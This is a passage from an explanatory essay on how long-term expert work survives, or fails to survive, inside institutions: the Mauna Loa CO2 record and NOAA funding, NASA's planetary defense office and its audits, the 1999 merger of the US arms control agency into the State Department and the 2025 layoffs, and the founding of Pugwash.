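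The pressure may also have done some good, because it gave Keeling a reason to study his data closely. Scientists who use their own measurements are likely to notice errors in them. The Scripps CO2 Program says a deep understanding of the longest records was a key factor in his later discoveries. This is a reason to combine monitoring with research, though a yearly quota still makes little sense.

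### One program or two

The officials who wanted to merge the programs also had reasonable arguments. In the late 1970s four agencies were paying for carbon dioxide research, and they argued constantly over which should be in charge. NOAA already ran the observatory and was adding ten stations around the world. A second group measuring the same gas on the same mountain looked like duplication, and a record kept by a permanent agency would not depend on one exacting scientist. Some of the motives were personal, as Keeling complained angrily about money and NOAA officials were tired of his demands.

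Keeling replied that NOAA might one day have problems of its own, and that the measurements were important enough to justify two parallel sets at one site. Ralph Keeling has kept the second program going for much the same reasons. The two groups can also check each other's measurements. According to Kalau, the observatory's continuous readings agree on average with separate Scripps samples to within a few hundredths of a part per million.

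The statistics support Keeling here. In one example from Weatherhead and colleagues, an instrument change halfway through a ten-year record makes the trend 1.8 times as uncertain, but only about 1.2 times as uncertain if a second instrument provides a good comparison, as a parallel program does continuously.

A second program protects against closure, though, only if it can survive whatever stops the first. Suppose each program has a 1 in 20 chance of stopping in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, both will stop in the same year only about once in 400 years on average. If half of the stoppages have a cause that affects both programs, both will stop in the same year at least once in 40 years on average.

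Several things could interrupt both the Scripps and NOAA records. Eruptions of Mauna Loa cut off the observatory's power for about five weeks in 1984 and again in November 2022. After the second eruption, scientists set up a backup analyzer on neighboring Mauna Kea in a little over two weeks, but full monitoring on Mauna Loa took about a year to resume. Scripps also depends on NOAA, which gives it a yearly grant, runs the observatory, maintains buildings at remote sites and has its employees collect samples for Scripps. In 1995 NOAA also took over from Scripps the job of supplying the world's calibration gases. Morgan and Keeling wrote in May 2025 that deep cuts to NOAA would probably leave them unable to keep the curve continuously up to date.

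The second program, at Scripps, has therefore protected the record better against a hostile official than against the collapse of NOAA. In the early 1980s it let Keeling keep his own standards when officials wanted to push him aside. But to survive without NOAA, Scripps would need its own staff and equipment at every site, which would cost far more money than it has ever had. Morgan and Keeling estimate that fewer than 30 people in the world make such sustained measurements, so neither program could quickly hire replacements.

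### The observatory in 2025 and 2026

On June 30, 2025, the White House released a budget document requesting no money for NOAA's climate research in 2026, the science magazine Eos reported. The proposal would have closed Mauna Loa and three other atmospheric observatories, according to The Daily Climate's *Mauna Loa Observatory faces closure under Trump budget proposal*.

The observatory stayed open, and NOAA's research office still existed in April 2026, when the White House again proposed to eliminate it. The request would cut NOAA's $6.2 billion budget by $1.6 billion, McKenzie (2026) reported. NOAA planned to end 35 projects and institutes. At a House hearing, the Republican chairman of the science committee joined Democrats in objecting, according to Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing*.

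Both appropriations committees have so far resisted. The House committee's bill would give NOAA about 1% less than in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations*. The Senate draft would provide $6.2 billion. When the Senate draft came out in November, neither bill had become law and the stopgap law was funding NOAA.

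The politicians defending NOAA have mostly talked about subjects other than carbon dioxide. The House chairman was worried about grants related to extreme weather. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans justify NOAA's funding by citing fisheries and weather forecasting in their bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Much as in 1958, the record depends on an agency that Congress values for its forecasts.

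Approved money can also arrive late. Balanced Weather's *White House releases FY27 budget proposal* reported that NOAA was awarding grants much more slowly than in previous years and suggested that the administration was doing this to cut science spending. A delay of a few months could be serious for a group like Scripps, which depends partly on a yearly grant.

The measurements have continued, and the average at Mauna Loa in August 2026 was 427.55 ppm, about 2 ppm higher than a year earlier. NOAA figures in Desdemona Despair's *Another record high for NOAA Annual Greenhouse Gas Index in 2025* (2026) show that the worldwide level rose by an average of 2.5 ppm a year from 2016 to 2025, more than three times as fast as when Keeling began. At that rate, even a network with 14 ppm of noise would detect the rise in about ten years.

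Scientists now need precise measurements mainly to see whether the yearly rise is changing. If the share of fossil-fuel carbon dioxide that stays in the air went from 50% to 55%, the yearly rise would increase from 2.5 to 2.75 ppm. By the formula, detecting the extra 0.25 ppm as a trend would take about 4 years with noise of 0.35 ppm and 47 years with noise of 14 ppm. In practice it would take longer than 4 years because the rise also varies with El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. In its *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2027*, the Met Office, Britain's weather service, expects an unusually strong El Niño to push the rise toward record levels.

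## Building a permanent office for planetary defense

For more than half a century, Charles David Keeling and his son Ralph looked for an agency that would treat measuring carbon dioxide as its own job. Asteroid searchers came closer to having one for their work in January 2016, when NASA opened the Planetary Defense Coordination Office.

A field has an institutional home when an organization has a unit with a defined duty, its own budget line, permanent posts and a way to reach decision-makers. If the unit has no defined duty, managers can drop the work when their priorities change. If it has no budget line, they can spend its money elsewhere, and if it has no permanent posts, the work may stop when one person retires. The unit also needs to reach decision-makers because somebody has to ask them for the other three.

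| | Defined duty | Own budget line | Permanent posts | Route to decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Find 90% of the largest objects | No, paid from planetary research | A small coordinating office | Through planetary science managers |
| 2014 | Find 90% of objects over 140 m; warn of impacts | No, paid from planetary research | One at headquarters | Through planetary science managers |
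| 2016 | The same, plus coordinating the government's response | The office managed its own money within planetary science | Seven or eight people, mostly part-time | A named officer within planetary science |
| 2025 | As in 2016 | As in 2016 | One full-time, the rest part-time | The same post, with an acting head |

### One manager and 64 awards

One manager could probably cope with the asteroid program at first. From 2002 to 2009 it had about $4 million a year and funded fewer than 20 projects, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014). By 2013 the program executive, Lindley Johnson, was responsible for 64 grants, contracts and purchase orders worth $20.5 million without any staff of his own, and the budget was about to double.

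Two groups of six people did much of the technical work. The Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts collected observations from around the world, and an office at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California calculated orbits and the chance of an impact. NASA paid for one through a grant and the other through a contract.

The auditors objected to how much depended on Johnson. He helped choose the scientists who reviewed proposals, recommended which ones to fund, monitored the grant recipients and approved their requests for more money. He told the auditors that his superiors had always followed his recommendations. The auditors found no fraud, but government standards call for dividing these jobs among several people.

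The shortage of staff also affected what NASA got for its money. The program gave the Arecibo radar and ATLAS, a new survey in Hawaii, grants worth more than $21 million in total, mostly for construction and running costs. The auditors thought NASA should have used contracts, which would have let it specify what it was buying. NASA's lawyers disagreed with one another about Arecibo, but Johnson said he used grants partly because, without staff, he found it hard to get through the formal process that contracts require. The Minor Planet Center had no emergency generator. Its director blamed its host institution, and NASA's $6.3 million grant set so few requirements for the host that Johnson could not fix the problem.

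The most serious gap was that NASA had no formal procedure for warning the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) if an asteroid threatened the United States, although NASA managers said they would alert it. NASA also had no formal procedure with the Defense and Energy departments in case the government needed a nuclear explosive to deflect an asteroid. Johnson thought the program needed at least four to six full-time posts.

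### What the office added

NASA officials used the 2014 audit to justify creating the new office, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets*. Johnson became its first head, with the title Planetary Defense Officer. Landis and colleagues list the office's duties as finding hazardous objects early, tracking them and issuing warnings, keeping people informed, and leading the government's planning for an actual threat. The old program became a unit within the office.

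The clearest gain was that NASA now had written rules for whom to warn and an official responsible for starting the process. Kelly Fast took over from Johnson as acting head in mid-2024. In early 2025 the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 passed 1%, and the rules required her to notify U.S. agencies and the United Nations, as Terp Magazine's *Planetary Protector* (2026) recounts. By then NASA also had agreements with FEMA, the Space Force, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, though the last three are non-binding.

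Other progress is harder to credit to the office. NASA and FEMA held their first asteroid exercise in April 2013, almost three years before the office opened, and the budget had been growing since 2010. The NASA Office of Inspector General attributes the rise in survey completeness since 2014 largely to NASA's reorganization and the work that followed. But astronomers found nearly 500 objects over 140 meters in 2014 and only about 400 in 2024. The list kept growing because the surveys kept running, and they might well have kept running under the old program.

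The office also had few staff. From 2016 it averaged the equivalent of 4.5 full-time employees, just reaching the minimum Johnson had estimated before NASA added DART, NEO Surveyor and a good deal of diplomacy to the job. Johnson retired in 2025, and by May the office had one full-time civil servant, a contractor and several part-time helpers. NASA employees' combined time equaled about three full-time jobs.

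The auditors concluded that the situation of 2014 "largely remains", which is slightly unfair because staffing had grown from one person's time to three. But NASA's 2023 planetary defense strategy contains 42 tasks for the office and others at the agency, and the auditors did not think the office had enough staff even to track them. Officials in some other NASA offices did not know they had tasks under the strategy.

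### A public service among explorers

The office belongs to NASA's Planetary Science Division. The auditors argue that this puts it at a disadvantage because the division's other offices exist mainly to explore the solar system, while planetary defense is an applied science that provides a public service. The figures below are for 2023, and the missions include planned ones.

| Office | Funding | Missions | Main output |
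|---|---|---|---|
| Flight programs | $1,062.5 million | 12 | Exploration |
| Planetary research | $310.6 million | 0 | Exploration |
| Mars exploration | $248.1 million | 9 | Exploration |
| Planetary defense | $135.5 million | 1 | Public service |

Reviewers judged missions by what they would teach about the planets, and they passed over NEOCam, the telescope that became NEO Surveyor. Such a rejection can make later ones more likely, since an office with few missions has few managers to argue for the next one. Planetary science's ten-year priority list did not include planetary defense until the 2023–2032 edition.

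The rank of the office's head is weaker evidence for the auditors' argument. They point out that no senior executive runs the office, but in March 2025 none ran Mars exploration or planetary research either. One official in the division agreed that the Planetary Defense Officer deserved a higher grade but said that other posts in NASA's science directorate were ahead in the queue.

The disadvantage also seems to apply mainly inside NASA. When the White House proposed canceling much of the agency's science in 2025, it kept NEO Surveyor but tried to end many exploratory missions. Politicians can see why looking for asteroids is useful even if they see little point in another mission to Venus. An applied program may therefore do worse than exploratory ones in an ordinary year, when scientists divide the money, but better in a crisis, when politicians decide what to cut.

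### The study that NASA did not release

NASA knew about these problems before the second audit. In its 2023 strategy, it called for an independent study of how it organized planetary defense and assigned the study to its Office of Technology, Policy, and Strategy. The office finished a draft in July 2023. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, NASA never released the draft because of "anticipated pushback" from the science directorate and the agency's leaders.

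The draft attributed the planetary defense office's troubles to low priority among scientists, competition from expensive projects such as the plan to bring rocks back from Mars, too few staff, a clash of cultures and an irregular structure. The office reached similar conclusions in its own review that September. It asked for a deputy, an executive officer and a higher grade for its head, and wanted one person to handle work with other U.S. agencies and another to handle work with other countries. Managers discussed the review in March 2024 but had not acted on it by January 2025. By the time of the audit, a government-wide hiring freeze had become an obstacle.

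In March 2025 NASA announced that it was closing the policy office as part of a wider restructuring. Nothing suggests that the asteroid study was the reason, but the closure removed the people who could have defended the study's conclusions. The public learned of the study only because the auditors described it. The auditors, who do not report to the science managers the draft criticized, told those managers to use the draft.

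Auditors may have been the asteroid program's best route to decision-makers. NASA created the office after the 2014 audit and committed money to NEO Surveyor after another in 2020. This account comes mostly from the auditors themselves, though, and both projects had other supporters.

### Other places to put it

The auditors propose keeping planetary defense where it is and running it more like a standard NASA program, with a written plan, milestones and regular independent reviews that would keep senior managers informed of what the office needs. Moving it to a program office outside the science division would go further, because it would no longer compete directly with Mars missions. But it would lose daily contact with the scientists who study asteroids.

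Either version would add paperwork, which about three people would currently have to handle. Johnson avoided contracts because he had nobody to handle the procedure, so adding more procedure without more posts could easily make things worse. NASA also already agreed to this in 2014, when it promised a formal program under its standard rules, with a plan by September 2015. Ten years later, auditors found that the office was still a "hybrid" that did not meet NASA's definition of a program office.

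Moving the work to a defense agency would suit the most extreme cases. The armed forces already watch the sky, and a nuclear explosive might be the only way to deflect a large asteroid discovered late. But other governments would have good reason to distrust a military program that prepared to set off nuclear weapons in space, and secrecy has already delayed the release of data on fireballs. A defense agency might also neglect asteroids more than NASA does, because hostile countries cause trouble far more often and would compete for its attention.

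An international body would match the danger better, since an asteroid can hit any country, and it might also share the cost. In 2010 the National Research Council suggested that the United States organize such a body to plan for asteroid threats. But Landis and colleagues report that NASA-funded searches account for more than 98% of all near-Earth object discoveries since 1998. A new body would either depend on NASA or have to persuade other governments to pay for telescopes they have so far done without.

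None of this settles who would deflect an asteroid. In 2008 Congress told the White House to recommend an agency to be responsible for protecting the country from an incoming object and deflecting it. In *Clarifying the Planetary Defense Mission*, a brief for the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, Garretson (2021) complained that five administrations had failed to respond. That is probably too strong, because NASA lists a letter on near-Earth objects that the White House science office sent to the Senate in October 2010, and there were five administrations only if Barack Obama's two terms are counted separately.

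The 2023 national strategy divides the development of deflection technology among NASA, the Space Force, the agency that maintains U.S. nuclear weapons, and the State and Commerce departments. Developing the technology is a smaller job than deciding to launch a mission and taking the blame if it fails. The planetary defense office is responsible for coordinating the response.

Coordination has limits even for ordinary equipment. The Arecibo radar collapsed in December 2020, and a 2023 study for NASA found that a new national radar could serve several agencies. But NASA does not build ground-based observatories, and the National Science Foundation does not build them for planetary defense. By the time of the 2025 audit, nobody had acted on the study. The main remaining radar, at Goldstone in California, was due to close for two years of maintenance starting in 2026.

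### Two international groups with borrowed staff

Astronomers and space agencies cooperate through two groups that a United Nations committee has endorsed. One of them, the International Asteroid Warning Network, connects people who find and track asteroids. Its signatories include space agencies, universities and individual astronomers. As of May 2025 there were more than 70, from about 30 countries. If they found a real threat, the network would send governments the asteroid's orbit, the odds of an impact and an estimate of the damage.

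The space agencies in the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group compare their plans and recommend how to respond in space to an asteroid threat. In May 2025 they practiced on an imaginary asteroid at a conference. The group can recommend a mission, but a government would have to build and launch it.

Both groups rely mostly on other organizations' employees. NASA coordinates the warning network, and its Planetary Defense Officer sits on the steering committee. A NASA-funded data archive at the University of Maryland helps with the coordination, according to Terp Magazine. This arrangement makes the network cheap and easy to join. But a cut at NASA would weaken both the American office and the international network, much as a cut at NOAA would affect both carbon dioxide records at Mauna Loa.

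### The office in late 2026

NASA agreed with five of the six recommendations in the 2025 audit, partly agreed with the other, on antennas, and set itself target dates for all six.

| Recommendation | NASA's target |
|---|---|
| Give the office a suitable management structure | March 2026 |
| Add ways to measure progress to the strategy | March 2026 |
| Check that NASA's antennas can handle NEO Surveyor's data | March 2026 |
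| Keep NEO Surveyor's funding stable | November 2026 |
| Plan how older telescopes will work alongside the new ones | November 2026 |
| Write a detailed long-range plan | March 2027 |

NEO Surveyor has received the money it needs, thanks partly to Congress. The office looks less settled. In September 2026, after the three March dates had passed and more than two years after Fast took over, Terp Magazine still described her as the acting officer. NASA had not promised a permanent appointment by any date, but an office with an acting head does not fully pass the test of permanent posts.

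The people who run the telescopes are even less secure, because most work for universities on NASA grants. Officials at the Catalina Sky Survey told the auditors that many of their small staff may retire soon and that their grants are not set up to train replacements on the job.

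## How the United States lost arms control expertise

Like asteroid surveys, arms control depends on tacit expertise, meaning skill that people gain by working with experienced colleagues and that documents do not fully record.

For example, American inspectors counted the warheads on Russian missiles under New START until the pandemic stopped their visits in 2020. The Russians told them how many warheads each missile at a base carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The Russians opened its nose, having covered the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes. If the Russians said one was not a nuclear weapon, the inspectors could test it for radiation.

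The treaty's protocol describes all this in detail, but a new inspector can't learn from it what to make of an oddly shaped cover, or of a two-hour delay before the missile is open. Someone who has been on twenty inspections has a fair idea of what is normal. Officials in Washington then have to decide whether to complain, which depends partly on what earlier teams let pass and what the negotiators meant by a particular phrase. Written reports help, but the people who wrote them could not know which details a successor would need.

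Inspectors also learned about more than the weapons they were sent to count. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, says in CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* that the visits helped American intelligence understand how Russia organizes its forces, and that the Russians learned about American forces in the same way.

For 38 years, many of the government's arms control experts worked in one small agency. The State Department absorbed it in 1999, reorganized what was left several times and laid off many of the remaining specialists in 2025. The agency's supporters blame the merger for the loss of expertise, but there were other causes too.

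### An agency with its own route to the president

President Eisenhower put a former governor, Harold Stassen, in charge of disarmament at the White House, where he clashed with the secretary of state. Kennedy wanted a separate agency, and Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in September 1961. Humphrey sponsored the bill in the Senate. Graham, the agency's former general counsel, testified to the Senate in 2008 that the official who presented the bill did not want the subject "buried in the State Department" (*A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process*).

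The State Department's main job is to maintain good relations with other countries. An official who accuses Russia of breaking a treaty, or presses Pakistan about its nuclear program, makes that job harder. Graham argues that when disputes over whether to do so stay inside the department, the officials responsible for relations with that country usually win.

The law therefore made the agency's director the principal adviser on arms control to the president as well as to the secretary of state. The staff did research, prepared and ran negotiations, informed the public and checked whether other countries kept their promises. The agency had a legal duty, its own budget, permanent staff and access to the president, so it met all four tests of an institutional home. It was also much smaller than the State Department. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Policy Agency Reorganization in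 the 105th Congress* put the agency's staff at about 250 in 1998 and its budget at $41.5 million. The State Department had almost 19,000 employees and a budget of $4.4 billion.

The best case for the agency's independence was its work on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The State Department, which was promoting a nuclear force that NATO allies would share, resisted the treaty. The agency argued for it almost alone within the government and then led the American side of the negotiations.

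Directors seldom bypassed the secretary of state to appeal to the president. Dean Rust, who spent more than 25 years at the agency, told ADST, which collects diplomats' oral histories, that most directors understood the risks of doing so. But the director had a separate seat at National Security Council meetings, so a president could hear the agency's view as well as the State Department's. John Holum, the last director, gave an example at a 1999 briefing (USIS Washington File, *Transcript*, 1999). The agency had argued that the president could no longer certify that Pakistan was not pursuing nuclear weapons. The State Department objected, but President George H. W. Bush eventually agreed with the agency.

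The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's influence rose and fell with presidents' interest in arms control. Nixon's White House cut its budget by 30% in 1973, and a later director, Fred Iklé, rebuilt it. Under Reagan, its leaders were "as often opponents as advocates of arms control", according to the Arms Control Association's *In Memoriam*, an editorial that nonetheless opposed abolishing the agency. Bush's secretary of state, James Baker, mostly bypassed it. Yet Reagan and Bush signed some of the most important treaties of the Cold War. Even before the merger, the Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* called the agency "a shadow of its former self" but argued for keeping it.

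### The price of a treaty vote

The State Department wanted to absorb the agency before Jesse Helms had the power to push for a merger. When the Clinton administration considered a merger in 1993, the Defense Secretary's office and the Energy Department supported keeping the agency independent, while the White House, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were neutral. According to Graham, only the State Department opposed independence.

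Republicans won the Senate in November 1994, and Helms became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. By then, senior State Department officials were proposing that the department absorb the arms control agency and the agencies for foreign aid and overseas information. Vice President Gore's rejection of that plan became public on February 3, 1995. On March 15, Helms announced his own plan to abolish all three agencies.

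Democrats blocked his bill for months. Congress then passed a version that required Clinton to close one agency of his choice, which most people assumed would be the arms control agency. Clinton vetoed it in April 1996, and the House failed to override the veto.

Helms then gained much more bargaining power. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production and possession of chemical weapons, was due to take effect on April 29, 1997, with or without the United States. The administration wanted to join by then so it could help set the inspection rules, but the treaty had to get through Helms's committee. In December 1996 the White House told Holum that the agency could not stay independent. All four of his assistant directors had left by early 1997, and Helms could refuse to act on any nominees to replace them.

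On April 17, 1997, Senate leaders said they would schedule a debate on the treaty. The White House announced the merger the next day, and the Senate approved the treaty on April 24. Officials called the timing a coincidence, but Rust and Stephen Ledogar, then ambassador to the main disarmament conference in Geneva, both told ADST that it was a deal.

Holum had asked his senior advisers whether to negotiate or fight, and they all favored negotiating. They wanted the new under secretary for arms control to have the right to disagree with the secretary of state in front of the president, which State Department negotiators found absurd. Holum recalls in *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again* that he raised the idea with Secretary of State Madeleine Albright in a car on the way to a White House meeting, where the two then took opposite sides. On the way back, she said that this had worked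 well and accepted the plan.

Under the final terms, the under secretary could attend National Security Council meetings on arms control and send memos to the president through the secretary, who could add comments but had to pass the memos on. Clinton formalized the right to attend in a presidential directive in June 1998.

The merger still needed a law, and the bill stalled over unrelated restrictions on abortion funding. In October 1998 congressional leaders moved the merger into a large spending bill, which Clinton signed. The agency closed on March 31, 1999, and its staff had T-shirts made that showed an ocean liner sinking into the State Department.

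### Duplication and advocacy

In *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Tierney (1995), a former special assistant at the agency, made the conservative case for closing it. He argued that existing treaties would take decades to carry out and that too little was left to negotiate to justify a separate agency, which then cost $61.2 million a year. He also thought it wrong to direct an agency to advocate arms control, which is only one way to protect a country.

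Others wanted to save money by removing duplicate press offices, legislative staffs and policy bureaus. This argument was weak for such a small agency. Holum said in 1999 that the agency and the State Department had turned out to do mostly different work, because the agency negotiated treaties and the department pressed individual countries to obey them. The agency had already shed 6% of its staff while its workload grew.

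A more persuasive argument was that a merger would bring arms control closer to the rest of foreign policy. Before the merger, Rust often had to persuade a State Department colleague and hope that this person could persuade the official in charge of the country concerned. Afterward, he could go to that official directly. He also pointed out to colleagues that human rights and drug control had no separate agencies.

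But the change that gave Rust better access left his superiors with less. The old agency could take an argument to the president if the secretary of state sided with a regional bureau, but now the secretary's decision was final. Rust still thought an independent agency was better, though he thought a president's policies and the director's relationship with the secretary mattered more than whether the agency was independent.

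That seems right about treaties. The merger's critics are most convincing on unwelcome warnings, such as the one about Pakistan, because an official who depends on the secretary of state for money and promotion has good reason to keep quiet.

### Holum's test

Holum defended the merger in public, telling an Arms Control Association lunch in March 1999 that the agency would otherwise have gone "down in flames". In the same speech, he said his biggest worry was that the department would lose the agency's institutional memory (*Arms Control Agenda After ACDA*).

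Most of Holum's staff were civil servants who had worked on the same subjects for 15 to 25 years. The State Department's dominant group was the Foreign Service, whose diplomats change jobs every few years. Holum said the merger would fail if people who had negotiated treaties "end up writing talking points for foreign service officers", but he was confident that this would not happen.

In 2013, Holum wrote that the reorganization "has failed". He wrote that the State Department thought the best use for its technical experts was to draft talking points and answer questions, and that experts were retiring, leaving in frustration or not joining. The under secretary's right to reach the president had also lapsed. When the department's specialists opposed parts of a nuclear deal with India between 2005 and 2007, they lost the argument inside the department and had nowhere else to take it.

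Holum negotiated the merger, so he had reason to blame those who came later. He also relied on Ratz's *Organizing for Arms Control*, a 2013 Harvard study that draws on case studies and interviews. But he had said in advance what failure would look like, which makes his judgment more credible than ordinary hindsight.

He put most of the blame on the next administration. The new structure was only 20 months old when George W. Bush took office and appointed John Bolton, who disliked formal arms control, as under secretary. According to GAO's *State Department* (2009), the department's inspector general found in 2004 that the three bureaus were badly suited to new threats such as nuclear terrorism, and that nobody had formally defined their responsibilities. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice announced another merger in July 2005.

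| Date | Arrangement | Bureaus for arms control and nonproliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1999 | Independent agency | 4 |
| 1999 | Arms control, nonproliferation and verification bureaus at the State Department | 3 |
| 2005–2006 | Arms control joins nonproliferation | 2 |
| 2010 | Arms control moves in with verification | 2 |
| 2025 | One bureau for everything | 1 |

The number of bureaus is a poor measure of expertise, and the staff figures from 2005 do not show a clear decline. FEDweek, a publication for federal employees, reported GAO's finding that the number of senior executives fell from 27 to 20 while the number of higher-ranking employees rose from 91 to 100. These figures cover only grades, so they do not measure what employees knew.

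The 2010 change created a less visible conflict of interest, because the same assistant secretary was now often responsible for both negotiating a treaty and judging whether inspectors could enforce it. Someone who has spent a year negotiating a treaty wants to believe that it can be enforced. The old agency had kept its verification staff in a separate bureau.

### The layoffs of July 2025

Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in April 2025 that he would cut the department's U.S.-based staff by 15%. *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025) reported that officials expected the plan to weaken the government's work on arms control, because one assistant secretary would replace two and the under secretary would also take on counterterrorism and drugs.

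The July 11 layoffs removed the entire Multilateral Nuclear Affairs team, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Laureates Agree*. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, put the cut at roughly 22% of the staff under the under secretary. Those staff also handle matters such as arms sales, so the percentage is a poor measure of how many treaty specialists left. In September, eight Democratic lawmakers asked Rubio for details, including which remaining officials had ever negotiated with Russia or China, according to the Office of Rep. John Garamendi.

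A nonproliferation official who had retired that March after 30 years wrote anonymously in The Foreign Service Journal (2025) about learning from predecessors and passing the knowledge on to successors. The official said the layoffs then left the successors' ranks "in tatters", and that nobody remained who knew how to handle the disarmament issues that come up every year at the United Nations and in Geneva. That last claim is probably too sweeping, but the layoffs did hit the people who were supposed to teach the next recruits.

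Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary, defended the reorganization before the Senate in March 2026. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, he said the two old bureaus were "often at odds with each other" and now worked together. Holum, by contrast, had argued in *Looking Back*, a 2005 article against Rice's merger, that clashing views lead to better policy.

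DiNanno's examples of the new bureau's success included an agreement on civilian nuclear power, five more that were ready, and over 100 diplomatic requests to stop shipments of missile parts. This is real nonproliferation work, but none of it limits the arsenals of countries that already have nuclear weapons.

Schwartz and Wier (2025), in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*, agreed with part of his case. Both had been senior State Department nonproliferation officials, and they found it hard to explain why two bureaus each had people working on biological weapons. But they thought funding and staff mattered much more than the number of bureaus, and that the main obstacle to new treaties was that Russia and China did not want them. They wrote this in June 2025, before the layoffs.

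### After New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving no legal limit on American or Russian long-range nuclear weapons. A shortage of experts did not cause this. In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, without inspections. Trump needed no negotiators to accept. He called the offer a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

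DiNanno argued that New START was no longer worth keeping because it left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and did not limit China. The administration wants a new agreement that covers both. Writing one would take more expertise than New START did. Inspectors could check compliance with New START by counting warheads on long-range missiles, but many shorter-range weapons sit in storage, and no treaty has let inspectors count them. China has never accepted inspections of its nuclear forces either.

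Such talks had not begun by December 2026. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping first discussed nuclear weapons as a group on November 19, in Shenzhen, China. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the three countries, with Britain and France, have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without concrete results.

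### Merger, idleness or retirement

Expertise could have faded after 1999 even if the agency had survived, because experts lose practice when there is little to negotiate and many of the agency's staff were nearing retirement. Each cause should have left somewhat different evidence.

| Cause | What it should have produced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The merger | Losses after 1999, mainly at the State Department | Specialists lost status there and left, but some of the best people had gone by 1997 |
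| Few negotiations | Losses in every agency, with a recovery when talks resumed | The United States negotiated New START in 2009 and 2010, and no successor since |
| Retirement | Losses wherever older experts worked, mainly from 2004 to 2014 | Holum reported retirements in 2013 |
| Layoffs | A sudden loss in particular offices | Whole teams disappeared in July 2025 |

Staff who had 15 to 25 years of experience in 1999 would have completed a 30-year career between 2004 and 2014. Retirement explains the timing of the losses, but every organization has retirements, and a well-run one hires replacements early enough to learn from the people leaving.

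New START is the best evidence against blaming the merger alone. Eleven years after the agency closed, American negotiators completed a complicated treaty with inspections in about a year, so the merger had clearly not destroyed the government's ability to negotiate by 2010. But the treaty doesn't show that the State Department was still training enough new experts, because the negotiators may have relied on people the old agency had trained, and the Pentagon and the Energy Department had experts of their own.

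The merger probably did hurt recruitment. Holum reported that civil service grades were declining and that the careers of Foreign Service officers who specialized in arms control were stalling. A lack of treaties would not by itself make the State Department favor generalists. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need to count specialists by years of experience at the State, Defense and Energy departments since 1990. The merger would be the more likely cause if only the State Department's numbers fell, and the lack of negotiations would be more likely if all three departments' numbers fell together.

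The threat of abolition also damaged the agency. Ledogar recalled that the best people began to leave after the 1994 election because they saw no future there. Some of them left while Holum was successfully defending the agency.

The merger's clearest effect was to make later changes easier. Helms announced his plan to close the agency in March 1995, and it took him four years, a treaty as leverage and an act of Congress. Rubio's bureau merger and layoffs took less than three months. Graham had warned in 2008 that an independent agency could recover from neglect, as it did under Iklé, but that one absorbed into the State Department might be very hard to revive.

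Even laws that still protected an office did not protect its staff. A physical scientist who managed more than $50 million in nonproliferation programs wrote in The Foreign Service Journal that their office would stay on the organization chart because Congress had created it by law, but the layoffs had eliminated virtually all of its working-level federal jobs.

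## Pugwash and scientific contact across the Cold War

The State Department's arms control specialists lost influence, and then jobs, when their superiors reorganized the department. Since 1957, scientists without such jobs have met privately with counterparts from rival countries at the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. For decades, the conferences had a small secretariat, no formal members and no written constitution.

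Pugwash is a transnational expert network, a group of specialists from several countries who meet regularly, as individuals, to discuss a common problem and take ideas home to their governments. It mostly avoided publicity, unlike campaigners, who put public pressure on governments. It also differed from a professional society, which serves the members of one discipline. Anyone who had attended a Pugwash conference counted as a "Pugwashite", but had no right to come to the next one. Diplomats follow instructions and can commit their governments, whereas scientists at Pugwash could suggest almost anything but could not make promises.

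### From a manifesto to a village in Nova Scotia

In December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned BBC listeners about the hydrogen bomb. He then drafted a statement that Albert Einstein signed shortly before his death the following April. Russell released the statement, known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, in London on July 9, 1955, with eleven signatures. It asked scientists to meet and look for ways to prevent nuclear war. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had worked on the American atomic bomb, chaired the press conference because Russell was afraid of technical questions, as Rotblat (2001) recalled in *The Early Days of Pugwash*.

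Within days Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist, offered to pay for the meeting if the scientists held it in Pugwash, the village in Nova Scotia where he was born. The scientists preferred New Delhi and sent invitations for December 1956, but Russell canceled because of the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. Eaton's offer still stood, and in July 1957, 22 participants from ten countries, including the Soviet Union and China, met at his summer home. The organizers had planned only one meeting because they thought it would probably break up in disagreement, but the participants voted unanimously to continue.

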